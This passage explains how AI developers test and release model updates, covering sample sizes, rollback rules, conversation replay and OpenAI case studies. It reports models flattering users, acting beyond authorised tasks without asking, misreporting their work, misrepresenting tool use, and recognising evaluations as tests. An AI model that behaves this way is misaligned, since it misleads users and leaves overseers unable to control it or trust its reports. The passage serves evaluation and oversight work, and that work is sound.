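| 89% | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 89.5% | 58,000 | 1 in 19,000 |

Picking the top scorer of the ten hypothetical checkpoints gains only about half a point over a random choice. Confirming a gain that small would take about 58,000 users per group, more than many developers will ever have. A small first stage is therefore mainly a check for serious harm, and a good result is only weak evidence that the new checkpoint is better.

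Comparing rare failures takes still more users. If the rate of serious failures doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the developer would need about 235,000 users in each group to detect the change reliably. It should therefore investigate individual serious failures instead of waiting for a statistically significant difference.

A rollback rule might stop the release if success falls by 2 points or if reviewers confirm one serious failure of a specified kind. Frequent checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If a developer applies a 5% significance test ten times as the data come in, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. That risk may be acceptable for a rollback, which usually does less damage than leaving a harmful model in place, but not for a claim that the new model is better.

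Each stage of a release also needs to last long enough for harm to appear. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. A few days may be long enough to detect crashes or obvious misuse, but not to learn whether users are still satisfied after three months.

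Early approval from users is therefore another proxy. People may like an answer that flatters them and later regret acting on it. Testing with more users only measures early approval more precisely.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the release.

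| Signal | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test (a live comparison on a small share of users) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
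| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought its behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its testers did not explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether these vague doubts should outweigh good metrics, and it chose to release the update.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

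The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, and the A/B test also counted those ratings, so the test partly measured what training had just optimised. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Testers may also have doubts about models that turn out well, so a bad outcome doesn't by itself show that OpenAI should have listened to them. But OpenAI didn't have to decide based on their doubts alone. No release test covered the behaviour they were worried about, so OpenAI could have postponed the launch long enough to write one.

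Afterwards, OpenAI said that problems with deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early testing phase for some launches, and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

In later monitoring work, OpenAI used models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to judge whether ChatGPT's behaviour might be the cause. OpenAI uses mood only to choose which conversations to examine. It does not train ChatGPT to improve users' mood, which avoids optimising the signal meant to reveal problems.

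### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests found that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without asking and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

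The model had also improved in being less likely to become "lazy" on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Averaging its scores for persistence and for staying within scope could have hidden the problem, because the same tendency to keep going might raise the first score and lower the second.

Unlike the warning about GPT-4o, which came from testers' impressions, the warning about GPT-6.1 Astra came from formal tests. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

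The decision looks prudent, but nobody can check it against results from users, because the model never reached them. According to OpenAI's system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the next Astra release, GPT-6.2, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This fault resembles one in GPT-6.1 Astra. The press report on GPT-6.1 Astra didn't name the two evaluations, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the same ones.

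### Replaying real conversations on a new model

Before release, a developer can test a model under conditions closer to real use by replaying conversations that users had with an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI and compared their forecasts with what happened after release (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). A replay can take place earlier than a shadow run because it uses stored conversations.

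1. They drew a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing information that could identify users, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model wrote the next answer.
3. An automated search looked for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions counted known kinds, and the share of answers with each kind became the forecast.
5. After release, they applied the same grading to the new model's real conversations.

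For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or writing prohibited sexual content. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had changed the method once after the model's release. They compared the forecasts with two alternatives, the first of which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The second covered only nine kinds of misbehaviour and used OpenAI's existing tests, which were built from difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before.

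| Change in the real rate | Replay more accurate than assuming no change | Replay more accurate than the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 kinds | 4 of 4 |
| By less | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| All | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

Overall, replay was not significantly better than assuming no change. It helped most when the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed a lot, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which kinds will. Across several GPT-5 releases, replay correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 84% of the cases with large changes. For the kinds of misbehaviour that the difficult prompts also covered, replay was right in 92% of such cases and the prompts were right in 54%.

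The typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was much further off. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a calculation but presents this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. A developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have released the model based on that forecast.

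To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations on GPT-5.4. A realistic replay would have produced the same rates as real use. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team has since fixed the difference they suspected most, but coding agents remain harder to replay because their work depends on files and network services that keep changing.

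Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional evaluations.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It also generates only the next answer, so it can't show how a user reacts to flattery over several weeks. A replay before the GPT-4o update might have revealed the sycophantic answers, but only if somebody had told the grader or the automated search to look for them.

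Researchers outside OpenAI can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With these older conversations, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports much larger errors for misbehaviour related to tool use, which is rare in WildChat.

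Williams and colleagues compared successive releases, not sibling checkpoints. Replaying the same conversations on every sibling would remove some of the error in comparing them, because flaws in the replay software would affect them all. But if one sibling misbehaved in 20 of 100,000 conversations, another would have to misbehave in about 35 before the difference was clear, assuming their failures are unrelated.

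### What to record for the next choice

Williams and colleagues could find the 21-fold error only because they had kept the forecast and used the same grading before and after release. A developer should keep a similar record for each choice:

- the requirements and pass marks, the number of attempts at each one, and the reason for any waiver
- every candidate's result on every item, including candidates that failed, along with their weights and the exact test set-up
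- the reason for the final choice, and each checkpoint's probability of selection if the developer chose at random among ties
- the forecast for the target, with a range, and the date for checking it
- testers' doubts, written down before the release even if the developer decides to go ahead
- the outcome on the planned date, including for releases that the developer withdrew, and the time and cause of any rollback

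These records can show how much weight a vague doubt deserves. Suppose testers had doubts about eight of the last 40 updates, and four of those eight caused serious problems, compared with two of the other 32. The rate of serious problems would then be 50% for updates that testers doubted and about 6% for the rest, which would be a good reason to delay the next update that testers find slightly off.
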